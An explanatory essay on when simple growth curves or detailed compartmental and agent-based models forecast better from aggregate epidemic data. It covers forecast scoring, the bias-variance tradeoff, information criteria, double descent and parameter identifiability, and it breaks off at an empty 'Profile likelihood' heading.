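# Detailed and simple forecasting models when only aggregate data are available

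## The models, the data and what counts as a better forecast

Forecasters often have only aggregate data, which are totals or averages over many individuals, places or periods, such as weekly case counts or national output, without the individual records. They can fit a simple model with two or three parameters, which are numbers estimated from data or set from outside knowledge. Or they can build a simulation model, which generates the outcome step by step from rules for how the parts of a system behave and may need dozens or hundreds of parameters. Epidemiologists, economists, demographers and hydrologists all face this choice.

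A hypothetical town of 50,000 people is ten weeks into an outbreak. The health office has only the number of new infections for each week. It wants to forecast next month's count and the outbreak's final size, the total number of people infected by the time it ends. Nobody has recorded who infected whom, how old the patients were or where they work.

### Three candidate models

A growth curve is an equation for the running total of cases, C, with no people or contacts in it. Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024), in *GrowthPredict*, provide software for fitting several such curves. Their Gompertz model has two parameters:

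dC/dt = r C e^(−bt)

Here r is the growth rate at the start, and b sets how quickly that rate decays. Solving the equation gives a final size of C(0) e^(r/b), where C(0) is the first count, so two parameters and a starting value determine the whole outbreak. The three-parameter generalised logistic model has the final size, K, as a parameter in its own right:

dC/dt = r C^p (1 − C/K)

The exponent p, between 0 and 1, allows for growth slower than exponential. Chowell and colleagues fitted this curve to 32 weeks of American mpox counts from 2022 and estimated K at roughly 28,000 to 30,000 cases. The epidemic was largely over by the end of those 32 weeks, but the town needs its estimate in week ten.

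A compartmental model tracks only the number of people in each state. The standard example is the SIR model, in which S people are susceptible, I are infected and can infect others, and R have recovered and are immune. Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan*, write it as three equations for a population of N people:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

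dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the average number of contacts a person has per day, multiplied by the chance that a contact between an infected and a susceptible person passes on the disease. A fraction I/N of each person's contacts are infected, so βSI/N people move from S to I each day. Infected people recover at a rate of γ per day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is the number of people one infected person infects while everybody else is still susceptible. If R0 exceeds 1, the outbreak grows, then slows as S shrinks. Growth curves describe the shape of this slowdown without modelling its cause.

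R0 also determines the epidemic's final size, F, which is the fraction of the population infected by the end. The two are related by R0 = −ln(1 − F)/F, which *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2007) uses to interpret fitted models. An R0 of 1.5 means that 58 per cent of the town catches the disease, and an R0 of 2 means that 80 per cent does. These results depend on the strong assumptions that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, β and γ never change, births and deaths have no effect, and people become infectious as soon as they catch the disease.

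An agent-based model follows individual people, households or firms and adds up what they do. *Covasim* (Kerr, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) describes one for COVID-19. Each simulated person has an age and a set of contacts at home, at school or work, and in the wider community. *The changing health impact of vaccines in the COVID-19 pandemic* gives the default network's averages as three people per household and 20 daily contacts per person at school, 16 at work and 20 in the community. For each contact between an infectious and a susceptible person, the program computes a daily probability of transmission (by default about 5 per cent in a household, 1 per cent at school or work and 0.5 per cent elsewhere) and draws a random number to decide whether infection occurs. Infected people then pass through stages of illness. One table in the *Covasim* paper gives a mean and a standard deviation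 for each of nine durations, and another gives five figures for susceptibility and severity in each of ten age groups. These 68 numbers do not include those needed to specify a contact network or a policy.

### Fitting a model and testing it

Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model's output matches observed data. For a growth curve, a computer can try many values of r and b and keep the pair that gives the smallest sum of squared differences between the curve and the weekly counts. Another common method uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts given particular parameter values. In *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) treat each day's reported cases as a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the model's output for that day. They search for the parameter values that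 make the reported series most probable.

Bayesian calibration keeps a range of parameter values instead of a single best set. The forecaster starts with a prior, the probabilities she gives to parameter values before using the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood. She then rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one, which gives the posterior, the probabilities of those values after using the data. Running the model forward with many draws from the posterior gives the posterior predictive distribution, a forecast that averages over the parameter values, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

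Grinsztajn and colleagues apply this to an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school in 1978, in which 512 of 763 boys fell ill within two weeks. From 14 daily counts of boys in bed, they estimated an R0 of 3.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 3.9, and an average recovery time of 1.8 days. The model reproduced the bed counts reasonably well. But under the final-size relation, an R0 of 3.2 implies that about 95 per cent of the school, or roughly 725 boys, would be infected, far more than the 512 who fell ill. Infections without symptoms might account for the gap, or the boys may have mixed less evenly than the equations require, and the bed counts alone are not enough to tell which.

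A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well. Weekly counts contain noise, such as when a laboratory closes for a holiday or a family of six gets tested on the same day. A model with enough free parameters can follow this noise closely, which improves its fit but worsens its forecasts. This is called overfitting. A simpler model usually trades lower variance (error from estimating parameters on limited data) for higher bias (error from the model having the wrong form).

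The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which scores forecasts on outcomes not used in calibration. The town's forecaster could calibrate each model on the first six weeks, forecast the remaining four, then add the seventh week to the calibration data and repeat. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, adds that a test should resemble the situation in which people will use the method, and should include reasonable alternatives. The forecaster would therefore use only the counts available at the time of each forecast, since late reports leave the most recent weeks incomplete. The forecaster would also compare the agent-based model with a growth curve, or even a forecast of no change.

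### Measuring forecast error

Once all three models have forecast the same weeks, the simplest way to compare them is by point error. The mean absolute error is the average distance between forecast and outcome. The mean absolute percentage error divides each distance by the outcome before averaging, so a forecast of 120 cases when 100 occur is off by 20 per cent. According to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, most textbooks recommend the percentage version, and it was the primary measure in the M-competition, a large contest among forecasting methods. The percentage version works poorly when counts are small. A forecast of six cases when two occur is off by 200 per cent, the same as a forecast of 3,000 when 1,000 occur, and the error is undefined for a week with no cases.

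Point error also ignores how sure the forecaster claimed to be, which matters to a hospital deciding how many beds to keep free. Coverage is the simplest check of this confidence. About 80 per cent of a forecaster's 80 per cent intervals should contain the outcome. The check matters because King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, found that some widely used ways of fitting outbreak models produce large errors together with far too much confidence. But a forecaster could achieve perfect coverage by making four out of five intervals so wide that they always contain the outcome and the fifth so narrow that it never does.

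The interval score closes that loophole by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for any outcome that falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the stated probability of a miss (0.2 for an 80 per cent interval). Lower scores are better. If the town's forecaster gives an 80 per cent interval of 100 to 200 cases and 150 occur, she scores 100. If 230 occur, she scores 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. A wider interval of 50 to 250 would score 200 in both cases.

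Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine several such intervals into the weighted interval score:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

In this formula y is the outcome, m is the median forecast, and ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th of K intervals. With no intervals the formula reduces to the absolute error, so the score is in the same units as the data. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected American forecasts, asked its teams for 11 intervals, from 10 to 98 per cent. The score is the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, according to *EpiFlow* (2026). *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the same 11 intervals.

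Reputable scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a case where 190 cases occur, one centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 31 and the other centred on 80 with a standard deviation of 27. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, ranks the first higher because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, ranks the second higher, at 87.8 against 103.9, because its intervals were closer to 190. The second forecast would probably have left a hospital better prepared.

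The ranking may also change with the horizon. Bracher and colleagues suggest inspecting scores separately for each horizon, since long-range errors vary more and can dominate an average, especially for cumulative counts. Brouwer and colleagues consider exponential projections generally unreliable beyond two weeks. For longer projections they used a compartmental model fitted to six weeks of COVID-19 data from Michigan up to 5 April 2021. Four weeks ahead, its 95 per cent range ran from 4,600 to 30,700 reported cases a day, and the recent trend was consistent with both continued explosive growth and decline.

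Final size is even harder to forecast. In the Gompertz model it depends on the exponential of r/b, so a forecaster who estimates that ratio at 5.5 when the truth is 5 overstates the final size by 65 per cent. The SIR model has a similar weakness. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) shows that infection counts often determine the model's final size poorly, though they determine the initial growth rate and the timing of the peak rather better. The best model for one of the town's two questions may therefore not be the best for the other.

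### Totals, parts and policies

The town could also ask how many of next month's patients will be over 70, or what would happen if it closed its schools. Forecasting a total, forecasting its parts and predicting the effect of a new policy are different tasks, and a model that does one well may not do the others well.

In November 2020, Kerr and colleagues calibrated the Covasim model to Seattle data while cases were rising steeply and new restrictions were about to start. Assuming that the restrictions would cut transmission by 15 per cent, they correctly predicted that the rise would stop. They underestimated deaths, although the true number stayed within their 80 per cent interval. They thought the underestimate probably arose because they had assumed that infections would remain concentrated among younger adults, as they had been over the summer. The model therefore probably got the age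 distribution of infections wrong, even though it got the overall trend right. The researchers also estimated that without the restrictions, daily infections would have been about three times as high by the end of the year. Nobody can check that estimate against observed infections, because the restrictions went ahead.

Brouwer and colleagues distinguish firmly between forecasting, which predicts what will happen, and scenario modelling, which projects what would happen under stated assumptions. They consider transmission models excellent for scenarios but notoriously poor at forecasting, because conditions soon depart from the assumptions. In Michigan, the eventual counts matched a scenario with 45 per cent less transmission than the model's starting point. Covasim is vulnerable to the same problem because its projections depend on assumptions about future testing rates and policies, as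 *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy of model forecasts* explains.

A good fit to totals also does not show that a model will correctly predict the effects of policies. Rahmandad and Sterman closely fitted a compartmental model to totals from agent-based simulations, but they caution that the two models may respond differently to the same intervention. A growth curve cannot predict the effect of closing schools, because nothing in its equation represents a school. The town may therefore have good reason to build an agent-based model even if a two-parameter curve forecasts its weekly count better.

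### The case for detail and the case against

A detailed model could forecast more accurately than a curve because it can represent causes that the curve omits. Suppose the ten weeks of counts come from the summer holidays and the schools reopen next week. A curve extrapolated from those counts will miss the effect of reopening, because the counts contain no trace of it. A model with classrooms and households could predict the jump. In *Infectious disease transmission models* (2025), the US public health agency CDC recommends agent-based models for situations like this, where people meet the same contacts repeatedly and individual differences affect the spread.

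But modelers must give every detail a value. The CDC notes that specifying each simulated person's age, vaccination status and movements takes a very detailed understanding of the population, and the Institute for Disease Modeling's *Agent-based models* describes calibration as notoriously difficult. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) counted 940 input parameters in the agent-based model that informed British policy in March 2020. Many, such as those for vaccination, were not in use at the time, but the researchers still thought it hopeless to seek an accurate, data-based value for every one. They also found that the model amplified uncertainty in the 19 most influential inputs up to threefold in its output.

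The standard way round this problem is to fix most parameters at the best published values and calibrate only a few, such as the transmission probability, as Kerr and colleagues advise for Covasim. The town's ten counts then have to determine only one or two numbers. However, the fixed values come from other places and earlier months, and any that do not suit the town will distort its forecast.

The size of a model is therefore a poor guide to how many parameters its user must estimate. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulating is not always understanding* that the number of components matters less than whether data constrain the free parameters. They are writing about explanation in cell biology and hold forecasting to different standards, but their example shows how a large model can leave little to estimate. Simulations of the cell's internal skeleton use only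 a few rules to follow hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins, and researchers can often measure the parameters of those rules separately in experiments on single molecules. A simulation of 50,000 townspeople might likewise leave only a handful of parameters to estimate if a census and a survey of contacts could supply the rest.

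## How forecast error changes as parameters are added

Simple models tend to have more bias and detailed models more variance, and for many models statisticians can calculate how the two trade off. Suppose next week's count is y = f + ε, where f is the expected count and ε is noise with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The forecaster calibrates a model on past data and forecasts ŷ. Different noise in those data would have led her to a different forecast, so let E[ŷ] be the average of the forecasts she would make over all the data sets that might have arisen. Her error is the sum of three parts:

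y − ŷ = ε + (f − E[ŷ]) + (E[ŷ] − ŷ)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the expected squared error:

E[(y − ŷ)²] = σ² + (f − E[ŷ])² + Var(ŷ)

The cross-products average to zero because next week's noise is independent of the past data and forecasts deviate from their own mean by zero on average. The first term is noise, which no model can remove. The second is squared bias, and the third is variance.

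### The cost of each extra parameter

Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, gives the average variance of the fitted values in least-squares regression as σ²p/n, where σ² is the noise variance, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. This holds whatever input values the experimenter chose. The result is exact for models that are linear in their parameters and often a fair approximation for others. If the only parameter is a constant, the fitted value is the mean of the data, which has variance σ²/n. With one parameter per observation, the fitted values equal the observations, so their variance is σ².

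For new observations at the same input values, the average squared error is therefore:

noise + squared bias + noise × p/n

Adding k parameters improves the forecast only if they cut squared bias by more than k × noise variance/n, where n is the number of observations. Suppose the noise variance is 100 and a modeller wants to add ten parameters. They add 10 × 100/20 = 50 to the forecast's variance with 20 observations, but only 5 with 200. If the new detail would remove 30 from the squared bias, adding it raises the expected squared error by 20 with 20 observations and lowers it by 25 with 200, even though the detail is equally true in both cases.

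Time-series models, which forecast each value from earlier values of the same series, follow much the same rule. Ledolter and Abraham (1981), in *Parsimony and Its Importance in Time Series Forecasting*, derived the approximate variance of the one-step forecast error for models with more parameters than they need. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, summarises the result as unnecessary parameters raising the mean squared error by 1/n. This matches the regression rule if the increase is for each parameter and relative to the noise variance. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order Selection for Same-Realization Predictions in Autoregressive Processes*, reached the same sum of squared bias and σ²k/N, where N is the number of observations used in fitting, for autoregressions, which forecast the next value from a weighted sum of the last k values. Chan, Huang and Ing (2013), in *Moment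 bounds and mean squared prediction errors of long-memory time series*, showed that the error added by estimating parameters is also proportional to their number in series where the effects of a shock fade very slowly.

In *How poorly does my forecast perform under a wrong ARIMA model?*, González Sopeña, Dasgupta and colleagues simulated series from a model with two parameters, one for the last value and one for the last shock. They then fitted that model and two simpler ones, each with only one of those parameters, to 100 observations. Estimation error added 1.74 per cent to the squared error of the correct model and about 1 per cent to that of each simpler model. Leaving out the last shock added a further 3.06 per cent, and leaving out the last value added 25.38 per cent, so the second parameter was worth including. By the break-even rule, the model without the last shock would have been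 better only with fewer than about 33 observations, where 1/n exceeds 3.06 per cent.

The rule gives the average variance over the range of the data, but forecasts usually go beyond that range. Suppose the town's forecaster fits a straight line to ten weekly values by least squares. The variance of the fitted line averages 0.2σ² over the ten weeks, as the rule predicts, but reaches 0.98σ² at week 14, four weeks past the data. Adding a squared term to let the line bend raises the average only to 0.3σ², but it multiplies the variance at week 14 by about nine, to 8.7σ².

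Some parameters can increase forecast error at long horizons much more than others. *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) reports that using the wrong number of past values in a time series model only marginally affects precision, but assuming too many unit roots makes long-range forecasts much less accurate. A unit root makes the effect of each shock permanent. A second one makes changes in the growth rate permanent too, so the forecast extends the latest trend indefinitely.

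### Alonso's argument about poor data

The urban planner William Alonso reached a similar conclusion thirteen years before Ledolter and Abraham, using a different argument. Planners in the 1960s were building large models of land use and traffic, and in *The Quality of Data and the Choice and Design of Predictive Models*, Alonso (1968) asked whether the available data were good enough for such models. He distinguished specification error, which comes from a model's simplifications, from measurement error in its input data.

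Alonso's main example compares a naive model, which has historically been wrong by 30 per cent, with a perfectly specified one that multiplies five inputs together. In a product, independent percentage errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if each input is 10 per cent wrong, the perfect model is wrong by about 22 per cent and is more accurate than the naive one. Alonso then applies both models to a country with poorer data, where the naive model is wrong by 40 per cent and each input by 20 per cent. The perfect model is now wrong by about 45 per cent, so the naive one is the better choice.

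Some operations amplify errors much more than others. If x is 10 ± 1 and y is 8 ± 1, their sum is 18 ± 1.4, an error of 8 per cent, while their difference is 2 ± 1.4, an error of 70 per cent. Alonso also extrapolates a population from two censuses, 100 ± 1 in 1950 and 105 ± 1 in 1960. If the growth rate stays the same, the forecast for 1980 is 115.76 ± 4.03. The error is 3.5 per cent of the population but about 38 per cent of its growth after 1960. A planner deciding how many roads to build needs to know that growth.

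Alonso illustrated the general argument by plotting two kinds of error against a model's complexity. As the model becomes more complex, specification error falls and the error passed on from the inputs rises. Total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the best model for prediction is the one that minimizes it. Poorer data increase the input error, which makes a simpler model best. Alonso admitted that he had no good definition of complexity. He suggested counting operations by how much they compound errors, but acknowledged that this was somewhat circular. He also stressed that he did not know whether the traffic models of his day were already too complex to minimize total error.

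Alonso was particularly wary of chains, in which each step's output becomes the next step's input. A typical highway model had 12 steps, beginning with employment, continuing through population and travel patterns, and ending by subtracting existing road capacity from projected demand. Modellers tested each step separately and then joined them. Alonso put the standard error of a chain of three regressions, each with a correlation of 0.9, at 34 per cent, without showing the calculation. One such regression explains 81 per cent of the variance, and a chain of three explains 0.81³, or 53 per cent, if their errors are independent.

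Agent-based epidemic models contain chains of this kind, running from contacts to infections to illness to reported cases, but they also contain feedback. When Alonso presented the paper, Britton Harris asked whether errors would build up as badly in models with negative feedback. Alonso found the suggestion intriguing but hard to assess. In the SIR model, whether an error in R0 shrinks or grows depends on the true R0. If the true R0 is 2, overestimating it by 10 per cent raises the predicted final size by only 6 per cent, because the simulated epidemic runs out of susceptible people sooner. If the true R0 is 1.5, the same error raises the predicted final size by 15 per cent.

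Alonso's input error is different from the estimation variance in the regression formula. His five-input example has no parameters to estimate, so all of its error comes from measuring the inputs badly. A longer series reduces estimation variance, but another year of case counts does not correct a contact survey from the wrong city. A simulation whose parameters all come from published studies has no estimation variance from the town's data, but it can have large input error. Alonso's list of error sources for a calibrated model includes errors in outside inputs, errors in the estimated parameters, and errors from using past parameter values for the future.

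Calibration can sometimes remove input error. If the five inputs in Alonso's product are wrong by the same percentages every year, the product is wrong by a constant factor, and one accurate past total is enough to correct it. His figures therefore apply best to models not calibrated on the quantity they forecast, or to inputs whose errors change over time.

### Estimating the penalty from the data

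The break-even rule requires the squared bias, which the forecaster does not know and cannot infer from the model's fit because of overfitting. In a least-squares regression with p parameters and n observations, the average squared residual is about noise variance × (1 − p/n) plus squared bias, while the average squared error on new data is about noise variance × (1 + p/n) plus squared bias. With a noise variance of 100, ten parameters, 20 observations and no bias, the average squared residual is about 50, but the average squared error on new data is about 150.

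Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, corrects for this gap, which is twice the noise times p/n. Ing and Wei write it for an autoregression with k terms as:

AIC = log(average squared residual) + 2k/n

The forecaster calculates the Akaike information criterion (AIC) for each candidate model and picks the model with the lowest value. With 200 observations, an extra parameter must cut the average squared residual by about 1 per cent to be worth adding. With ten observations, it must cut it by about 18 per cent.

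Ing and Wei proved that, as a series gets longer, the autoregression chosen by AIC eventually forecasts as well as the best candidate. Earlier proofs covered only forecasts of an independent copy of the series, but forecasters usually need the next value of the series they observed. Ing and Wei's proof assumes that the true process depends on infinitely many past values, and that the number of lags in the largest candidate grows more slowly than the square root of the series length. The result therefore offers little guidance for a series of ten weekly counts.

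The approximation behind AIC becomes inaccurate in short series. A model with as many parameters as observations can fit them perfectly, which makes the logarithm minus infinity while the penalty is only 2, so minimizing AIC would select the most overfitted model. A corrected version, AICc, reduces this problem by increasing the penalty. On the usual scale, where AIC's penalty is 2k and k includes the noise variance, AICc adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). With ten observations, the penalty for three parameters rises from 6 to 10, and for six parameters from 12 to 40.

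Even a good selection criterion relies on noisy data, so the more candidate models it compares, the more likely it is that one fits well by luck. McLeod (1993), in *Parsimony, Model Adequacy and Periodic Correlation in Time Series Forecasting*, describes a test on 30 rivers with 37 to 64 years of monthly flows, in which he and his colleagues withheld the last three years. For each calendar month, one method searched 4,096 possible autoregressions using AIC and a stricter criterion, BIC. Its forecasts were very poor compared with those of other methods. The best forecasts came from autoregressions with the fewest terms needed to pass checks for patterns left in the residuals. The search always produced models with more parameters than these.

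Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring values to err in the same direction, reduces the information in a series. If a growth curve's errors have a correlation of 0.5 from one week to the next, ten weeks of data provide about as much information about the average level as four independent weeks would. A likelihood that treats the ten errors as independent overstates the evidence for extra parameters, and AIC's penalty is then too small. Modelling the correlation corrects this but takes at least one more parameter.

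Cross-validation measures forecast error directly, without the formula. In its basic form, the forecaster leaves out one observation, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing one and repeats this for every observation. This works well for independent data. In a time series, however, the weeks on either side of the missing one share some of its noise, so a flexible model can predict it deceptively well. The method also tests how well a model fills gaps between known weeks, but the town needs to predict weeks after the data end.

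The usual alternative is a rolling out-of-sample test, which always forecasts later values from earlier ones. Ing (2007), in *Accumulated Prediction Errors, Information Criteria and Optimal Forecasting for Autoregressive Time Series*, studied a version that ignores the errors from the earliest forecasts, when the model has little data. The town has too few weeks of data to ignore many errors. If its forecaster starts after week six, she has only four one-week errors by week ten. Even if these were independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of their average square would be 71 per cent of its expected value, far too large to detect a 10 per cent difference between models. The early fits also use only six or seven observations, so the test overstates how much extra parameters increase forecast error at week ten.

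Kunst (2008), in *Cross Validation of Prediction Models for Seasonal Time Series by Parametric Bootstrapping*, suggests supplementing such tests with simulated data. The forecaster generates many artificial series from each candidate model, conditional on the observed data, and measures how well every candidate predicts them. This shows which model is safer to use when a different candidate is true, but it cannot reveal a process that none of the candidates contains. Aue and Burman, in *Estimation of prediction error in time series*, point out that time series, unlike independent data, still have no fully established method for estimating prediction error.

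### When the number of parameters misleads

Each parameter adds noise/n to the variance when every parameter is free to follow the data, but forecasters often restrict them. Suppose the noise variance is 100 and there are 20 observations, so a free parameter adds 5. If leaving out a particular effect would add 4 to the squared bias, then under the break-even rule the forecaster should omit it. She would do better to estimate the effect and halve the estimate. Halving cuts the variance to a quarter, 1.25, and leaves half the effect missing, which adds a squared bias of 1. The total is 2.25, compared with 5 for fitting the effect freely and 4 for omitting it.

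Shrinkage means pulling estimates towards zero or another chosen value, for example with a Bayesian prior. This reduces variance, and the effective number of parameters measures how much remains. One definition multiplies the average variance of the predictions by n and divides by the noise variance. This gives p for ordinary least squares, but 2.5 for ten separate effects that the forecaster has estimated and then halved. Fixed parameters, such as the 68 values in the Covasim tables, don't increase this number, but they still add bias if they are wrong.

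Theory can also reduce the number of free parameters without removing the detail. Box gives the example of an engineer who wants to predict the concentration leaving a stirred tank from the concentrations that entered it earlier. She could estimate a separate weight for every past interval, but if she knows something about mixing, she can assume that the weights decline by a constant ratio. She then has only two parameters to estimate, the first weight and the ratio. This helps only if the assumption is roughly right.

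### Double descent

Very large neural networks seem to contradict this argument, because they can predict new data well even when they have far more parameters than observations and fit their training data perfectly. As a modeller adds parameters, the error on new data may fall, then rise, then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training point.

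A linear model shows why. When it has as many parameters as observations, there is generally only one exact fit, and it may need huge positive and negative coefficients to pass through every noisy point. With more parameters, there are infinitely many exact fits. Common fitting methods then give the one with the smallest coefficients, a form of shrinkage that often makes the fit much smoother between the points.

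*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) measures this with effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in parameter space that the data determine:

effective dimensionality = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + z)

Each λᵢ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move in one direction, and z is a positive constant. A direction with a large λ adds nearly one to the effective dimensionality, and a flat direction adds nearly zero. In both linear models and neural networks, the effective dimensionality was high for models that could only just fit the training data, and lower for larger models that predicted better. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly argues that, beyond the peak, extra parameters create more flat directions and spread the signal among them, so larger models find solutions that fit equally well and are easier to compress. The paper also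 notes that double descent appears outside neural networks, for example in random forests, which average many decision trees.

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) plots error against the effective number of parameters for decision trees, boosting and a type of linear regression. On these plots, the second descent disappears and the familiar U-shaped curve returns. This required measuring the effective number at new inputs. At the original inputs, a model that fits every point exactly reproduces the old noise, so its expected squared error on new observations is twice the noise variance, however many parameters it has. Double descent is therefore good evidence against measuring a model's complexity by counting its parameters, but not against the tradeoff between bias and variance.

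A simulator fitted to one short series would benefit from extra parameters only under demanding conditions. The calibration method would have to select smooth or modest solutions from the many that fit, but an ordinary search may stop at any of them. The extra parameters would also have to share the signal, as interchangeable features do in a large network. In an agent-based model, however, transmission rates at school and at home have separate meanings, and two settings that fit the same ten weeks can give very different forecasts once the schools close. Finally, because the town is forecasting later weeks, smoothness between the observed points would have to improve forecasts beyond the last one.

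Large models are more promising if they can learn from other series. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, is a neural network with 330 million parameters trained on more than a trillion time points. It forecasts a new series without fitting any parameters to it, so the new series adds no estimation variance. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested it on 7,200 simulated series of 24 to 200 points, forecasting 12 steps ahead. Its average error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length, while every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best for at least one combination of process and length. The classical methods did worst on series with only two seasonal cycles. The automatic methods included the correct type of seasonal model, but they had too little data to fit it and used models without seasons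 instead.

With four or more cycles, the automatic version of a correctly specified classical model was 21 to 24 per cent more accurate than TimesFM-3. On 101 macroeconomic series observed after the documented training data, the accuracy of the network and the classical methods did not differ significantly. A simulator could use the same strategy if its builders had many comparable outbreaks for setting its parameters, but the new outbreak would have to resemble the old ones. The network's advantage also depended on the horizon. For a process that followed a logistic curve and levelled off, TimesFM-3 and two similar models wrongly forecast a decline 25 to 48 steps ahead. The town's cumulative case count would follow a similar curve.

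## Why many parameter sets fit the same curve

The break-even rule gives a model's average prediction error, but individual parameters can be very uncertain even when that error is small. A model may fit ten weekly counts closely while the counts barely constrain its parameters, because a change in one parameter can cancel the effect of a change in another.

### One growth rate, three outbreaks

At the start of the town's outbreak almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the SIR equation for infected people becomes:

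dI/dt = (β − γ)I

The number of new cases per day is then βI(0)e^((β−γ)t), where I(0) is the number infected on the first day. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. Its slope gives β − γ and its intercept gives βI(0). The forecaster rarely knows I(0), so she can choose almost any β and adjust γ and I(0) to keep the same line.

Suppose cases grow at 0.1 per day, which doubles them every week. Since R0 = β/γ, it equals 1 + (β − γ)/γ, or 1 + 0.1 × the infectious period in days. Three very different diseases produce this growth:

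| Infectious period | γ per day | β per day | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 10 days | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 5 days | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

All three fit the early counts equally well, although they imply final sizes from 58 to 94 per cent of the town.

A more realistic model makes the ambiguity worse. The SEIR model adds an exposed stage, E, for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. Early growth of 0.1 per day then implies R0 = (1 + 0.1 × latent period) × (1 + 0.1 × infectious period). With an infectious period of ten days, R0 is 2 if there is no latent period and 3 if the latent period is five days. *Modeling Post-death Transmission of Ebola* describes the same difficulty. The early growth rate did not determine R0, even though earlier research had put Ebola's latent period at 8 to 12 days, its infectious period at 5 to 9 days and its fatality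 rate at about 70 per cent.

### Structural and practical identifiability

*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) separates two reasons a forecaster may fail to recover a parameter. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine it uniquely. It is practically identifiable if the available data, despite their noise and gaps, determine it precisely enough to be useful.

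A simple example of a structural failure is the formula θ₁ exp(θ₂x + θ₃). Doubling θ₁ has the same effect as adding about 0.69 to θ₃, so no amount of data on the output can determine θ₁ and θ₃ separately. A milder failure occurs in exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t), where swapping the two parameters leaves the curve unchanged. Perfect data narrow the answer to two possibilities, and requiring θ₁ to be the larger parameter leaves only one.

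The SIR model's β and γ are structurally identifiable from a complete curve of new cases. The straight line is an approximation because growth slows as people catch the disease, and how much it slows depends on β. Early in the epidemic, though, different values of β produce almost the same slowing. When 1 per cent of the town has caught the disease, daily growth in new cases has fallen from 0.1 to 0.0975 if R0 is 3 and to 0.0960 if R0 is 1.5. Nobody could see that difference in weekly counts. At 10 per cent the figures are 0.075 and 0.061, which a forecaster with good data might be able to tell apart.

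### Unreported cases and the peak

That assumes the town finds every infection. If it finds only some of them, the forecaster must also estimate the fraction reported. During exponential growth this fraction only changes the height of the line, so she cannot separate it from I(0). Later, she also has trouble separating it from β. Suppose the town has reported 5,000 cases and growth has slowed to 0.061 per day. An R0 of 1.5 with complete reporting explains this, but so does an R0 of 3 with five in eight infections reported, because 8,000 people have then caught the disease, leaving fewer to infect.

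The cumulative case count at the peak gives R0 only if the fraction of infections reported is known. The number of infected people stops rising when S/N falls to 1/R0, which happens after a third of the town has caught the disease if R0 is 1.5 and after two thirds if R0 is 3. A count of about 16,700 cases at the peak, a third of the town, therefore fits either an R0 of 1.5 with complete reporting or an R0 of 3 with half of infections reported.

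In principle, R0 can be estimated from the curve once the decline after the peak is included. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, proved that the ratio of the final rate of decline to the initial rate of growth determines R0. The share of cases reported need not be known if it stays constant, since multiplying all the counts by the same number changes neither rate. By their formula, cases in the town would eventually fall by about 4 per cent a day if R0 is 3, 6 per cent if it is 2 and 7.5 per cent if it is 1.5.

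They then fitted the SIR model to 84 days of Omicron cases in New York City, from November 2021 to February 2022, and found two good fits with almost identical curves. One has an infectious period of 2.9 days and an R0 of about 1.5, while the other has an infectious period of 25.6 days and an R0 of about 5.5. The first fit implies that 59 per cent of the susceptible population caught the variant, and the second implies that nearly everybody in that population did. The growth rates of the two fits agree to within 1 per cent. London's data gave a similar pair, with infectious periods of 1.9 and 29.1 days.

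The two New York curves separate in the tail, but least squares gives the tail little weight because its counts are small compared with those at the peak. Estimating the growth and decline from the logarithm of the counts gave a third answer, an R0 of 3.5 and an infectious period of ten days. This method uses the tail, but it assumes that people's behaviour and the city's testing stayed the same from the first weeks of the wave to the last, which seems doubtful.

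### Profile likelihood

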